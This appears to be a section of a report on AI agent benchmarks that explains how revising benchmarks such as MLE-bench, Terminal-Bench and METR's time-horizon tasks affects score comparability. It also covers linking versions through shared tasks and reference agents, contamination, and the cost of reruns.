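Adding tasks from new fields or repairing old ones can make a benchmark a better test, but it also changes what a score means, so a 60% medal rate on the original MLE-bench is not equivalent to 60% on a revised set. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem because every agent faces the same tasks. However, its faults remain, its solutions spread into training data, and the best agents' scores eventually cluster near the top. MLE-bench's maintainers accepted these drawbacks when they postponed their repairs.

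Suppose agent A scored 60% on version 1 of a benchmark. A year later, a newer agent, B, scores 55% on version 2. Anyone who plots the two scores on one graph will see a decline. The maintainers then rerun A on version 2:

| Agent | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (older) | 60% | 40% |
| B (newer) | not run | 55% |

On the same tasks, B is 15 points ahead, so agents have improved and version 2 is harder.

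It is less clear how B would have done on version 1. If version 2 takes 20 points off every agent's score, B would have scored 75%. If it takes off a third, B would have scored 82.5%. If it divides every agent's odds of success by the same number (2.25 in A's case), B would have scored 73%. Rerunning only one agent cannot show which of these is right.

Even the 15-point lead could be misleading. If version 2 uses competitions from the past year, B's backbone model may have been trained on their solutions, while A's model predates them.

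### Comparability in published results

Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards (the reports AI laboratories publish with new models) for flagship models from seven laboratories between 2024 and 2026. They counted a result as comparable if the laboratory had tested its previous flagship on the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and harness. Only about a third of the agentic results met this standard. The others may still help readers compare models released at about the same time, but they are poor evidence of how much a laboratory's models have improved.

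Laboratories sometimes have good reasons to switch benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing that benchmark with SWE-bench Pro because of growing contamination. The last flagship card to report SWE-bench Verified appeared two months later, in April 2026. OpenAI's move to MLE-Bench Revised also interrupted the series of scores, because results on the revised set are not directly comparable with those on the original competitions.

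### Version labels

The simplest precaution is to number each version and record exactly what it contains. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, does this with a manifest that identifies the tasks, websites, code and operating system images in each release. When something needs correcting, the maintainers publish a new manifest and leave the old one unchanged. They advise comparing results only within the same release.

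According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update to this mathematics benchmark addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Without the "v2" label, readers could easily mistake score changes caused by the corrections for changes in the models.

Benchmarks can also change when nobody edits them. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed repair within months of release, despite extensive checks beforehand. In 12 of the 28, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. MLE-bench runs offline, which removes some of these risks, but it still depends on Kaggle for data.

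A version label should cover the time limit and harness as well as the tasks. At Terminal-Bench's standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex harness than with Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. A new version that changed only the time limits could therefore make one harness look much better or worse.

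*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making software faster, revised its tasks and checks between versions 1.0 and 1.1. It also moved to another evaluation platform, gave two agents new harnesses and changed the reasoning effort of two others. It does not compare scores across the versions, which is wise because nobody could tell which change had caused a difference. Version labels can warn readers against such comparisons, but maintainers need something that links the versions to make the scores comparable.

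### Shared tasks and rerun agents

Designers of educational tests have long faced the same problem with different versions of an exam. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that they usually link scores across versions through questions that appear in several versions or people who take several versions. The equivalents for agent benchmarks are shared tasks and reference agents that are rerun on different versions.

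Keeping some tasks the same across versions is the cheaper option. If version 2 keeps 50 of the original 75 tasks and the maintainers have saved each old agent's results by task, they can compare old and new agents on those 50 without rerunning anything. This requires the same files, grading, time limit and hardware in both versions. The shared tasks are also the oldest ones in version 2, so their solutions are more likely to be in newer models' training data.

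Rerunning agents on the changed tasks avoids relying on the old ones. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the repaired version, 2.1. The two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958, but individual scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents moved by up to three places.

No single correction would convert the old scores into new ones. Most agents scored higher after the repairs, but the two weakest scored slightly lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them did little for agents that could rarely solve hard tasks. Five tasks accounted for more than 60% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The pass rate on each of the five rose from at most 15% to more than 50% after the repairs, because the original tests had often rejected valid solutions.

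METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger update, in which METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, moved to different evaluation software and produced new time horizon estimates for 14 of 33 models. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

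These changes made progress look faster. Since 2023, the horizon of leading models had doubled every 165 days on the old version and every 131 days on the new one. The two estimates used slightly different sets of models, and their confidence intervals overlap. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days on both versions, partly because METR had no new results for models from before 2023 and used their old scores in both trends.

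Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a line to the logarithms of the old and new horizons of seven models. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same amount, the slope would have been 1. It was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model with twice another's horizon on the old version has

2^1.206 ≈ 2.3

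times its horizon on the new one. Seven models give only a rough estimate. Costa calculates that it would take about 23 to 31 models to detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%, though fewer might suffice if researchers chose them to cover a wide range of ability.

Dong and colleagues divided ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half, and linked them by rerunning only three reference agents. The accuracy was within one to three points of what they would have had from rerunning every old model. This is encouraging, but both halves came from the same benchmark, so the test was easier than linking versions with different kinds of tasks. Three agents may be enough to estimate the average change in difficulty, but too few to show whether the change affects weak and strong agents differently.

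### Frozen anchors

Dong and colleagues freeze the baseline and reference that anchor their graded scores, and record the date, so later entrants cannot change an old score. New tasks get their own baseline and reference, which puts both versions on the same kind of scale.

Running times need extra care because a faster computer can make an agent's program look better. Dong and colleagues keep the baseline and reference programs, rerun them on the same machine as the agent's program, and use only the ratios between the times.

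MLE-bench's saved human leaderboards are frozen anchors too. They fix the standard for gold in each competition, but gold may still be harder to win in some competitions than in others. Entrants in a 2026 competition can use coding agents, so its gold threshold may be much harder to reach than one from 2016. Replacing old competitions with new ones could therefore lower an agent's medal rate even if the problems were equally difficult. Running reference agents on both sets would measure the total change, but would not separate the effect of stronger entrants from that of problem difficulty.

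Ratings also need anchors when they come from agents competing against one another. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe Game Arena, where language models play ten games including chess and poker. After adding 16 models to the original 23, they kept the average rating of a group of earlier models fixed so that the new models would not shift the whole scale. Individual ratings could still change, and GPT-5.5's fell from 310.6 to 283.6.

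*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses anchors to extend a scale with newly generated questions. It starts with a bank of questions of known difficulty. If these are too easy or too hard for a model, a program writes new ones, and a panel of reference models attempts them to establish how hard they are. The panel has to be strong enough, because if every member always fails a question, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. For machine learning engineering, each attempt by a panel member could also take a day.

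Linking benchmarks statistically can make new runs unnecessary if enough models already have scores on several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a common scale using average scores. One weakness of this method, noted in the paper, is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves gives its questions about twice as much weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) also links average scores, but weights each benchmark according to how similar its description is to the others, which should reduce this problem.

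### Dated windows and hidden tests

None of these links prevents a newer model from having seen the tasks in training. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by collecting programming problems from regular online contests, recording when each was released, and testing a model on those released after its training data ended. To compare two models fairly, it uses problems released after both models' training data ended.

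In their results on problems from the website LeetCode, DeepSeek's scores dropped sharply after August 2023, GPT-4o's after October 2023 and Codestral's after January 2024. If harder problems were the cause, all three models' scores should have dropped at about the same time. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o, the drop came close to the model's release or its training data cutoff, so contamination is a likely explanation.

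A later window leaves fewer problems. Of the 511 that Jain and colleagues had collected by May 2024, 349 dated from September 2023 or later, which is still plenty. The collection has kept growing. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reports that the collection's sixth release has 1,055 problems, up to April 2025.

Suitable machine learning competitions are scarce. The 75 competitions in MLE-bench span more than a decade, or about seven a year, so a benchmark limited to one year of similar competitions would have about seven tasks, each worth about 14 points out of 100. Maintainers could find more by being less selective, but they would have more tasks to prepare. *MLRC-Bench* is designed to grow as new competitions appear, and its eighth task would account for an eighth of its average score.

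Hidden test sets are another defence, and they work best with data that has never been public, unlike most of MLE-bench's data. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) suggests rotating hidden sets to keep evaluations up to date. The maintainers could replace the hidden set at intervals, run the reference agents on both the old and new sets, and then publish the old one for inspection.

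Keeping tasks secret makes their faults harder to find. Public reports or an outside audit had already identified about half of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench. If the tasks had been secret, the maintainers would have had to find those faults themselves.

### What a renewal costs

Retesting old agents on MLE-bench quickly becomes expensive because each run lasts 24 hours. The estimates below assume three runs per task at about $36 to $97 each, the combined language model and hardware cost that Brilliantov and colleagues gave for one run of their agent.

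| Agents and tasks rerun | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 agents on all 75 tasks | 108,000 | $162,000 to $437,000 |
| 3 reference agents on all 75 tasks | 16,200 | $24,000 to $65,000 |
| 3 reference agents on 15 changed tasks | 3,240 | $5,000 to $13,000 |

The last option works only if the other 60 tasks and the running conditions are unchanged. A new harness or time limit would require running those tasks again too.

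Changing a benchmark's harness can be expensive. For Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues kept 28,573 old games for 15 models and spent only $11,700 on further games between existing pairs. Eight other models had to play again with an updated harness. They played 34,725 games, about 4,300 per model, which is not far below the 5,100 for each new model. Judging by the remaining expenses, this cost about $420,000.

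Scheduling fewer games between models whose order was already clear saved money. Adding the 16 new models cost $639,100, compared with an estimated $1.8 million if every pair had played the maximum number of games. MLE-bench could similarly use more seeds for agents with close scores, but it could not reuse results on a task whose data had changed.

Running only some of the tasks also saves money. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) tested this on an agent that its developers kept changing, using a benchmark of about 520 tasks. With 100 tasks chosen at random, the estimated pass rate was off by 3.0 points on average, and the rank correlation with the full results was 0.77. A method that weighted the tasks reduced the error to 2.3 points and raised the correlation to 0.89. This may be accurate enough to show that a new version of the benchmark is much harder, but not to rank agents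 a point or two apart.

Other evidence suggests that rankings can be more reliable than scores. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a study by Ndzomga that used subsets of tasks to compare agents after a change of harness, and found that the rankings remained reliable but the absolute scores did not. Rankings are easier to preserve when the agents differ widely in ability, so these results need not conflict. A maintainer would have to test a subset on the agents it is supposed to compare.

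Some agents cannot be rerun. Nearly half the entries on MLE-bench's public leaderboard have no public source code. METR tested o1-preview, the backbone model of the best MLE-bench agent of October 2024, on its new tasks shortly before OpenAI retired the model. METR left out other models because they were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the harness. Maintainers should therefore choose reference agents before they need them, preferably with open-weight models that anyone can keep, and save the exact harness. Costa also recommends repeatedly testing a panel of open-weight models.

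### Which design suits which purpose

Tracking progress requires the strongest links between benchmark versions. A sensible design would keep a core of unchanged tasks, add a dated set of new tasks at regular intervals, and run the same reference agents on every version. These agents should range from weak to strong, because repairs to Terminal-Bench affected weak and strong agents differently.

**To choose an agent**, a company can run all the candidates on the latest version of the benchmark, so it does not need a link to old scores. The tasks, hardware and time limits should be like its own. A slow harness, for example, may suit someone who can leave it running overnight. After an update to the agent, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* recommends repeating only the tests that the change affects, with more testing when the stakes are high. It also suggests a trial period in which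 the agent works alongside the usual process but its output is not used.

Training agents requires many varied tasks, which task generators are well suited to producing. Scores on these training tasks don't need to be comparable from month to month. But developers need a separate, stable test set to measure whether the training helped, and clear version records so they can keep the test tasks out of the training data.

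Assessing risk requires recent hidden tasks, generous time limits and careful checks for valid solutions that the grader rejects. When a laboratory is deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, a score that is too low can be more dangerous than one that is too high. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time, so the standard score may understate what an agent could do with more time.

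A risk threshold tied to a benchmark score must change when the benchmark does. In the example at the start of this section, a threshold of 60% on version 1 would have flagged agent A. If the laboratory kept the 60% threshold for version 2, it would miss both A and the more capable B.
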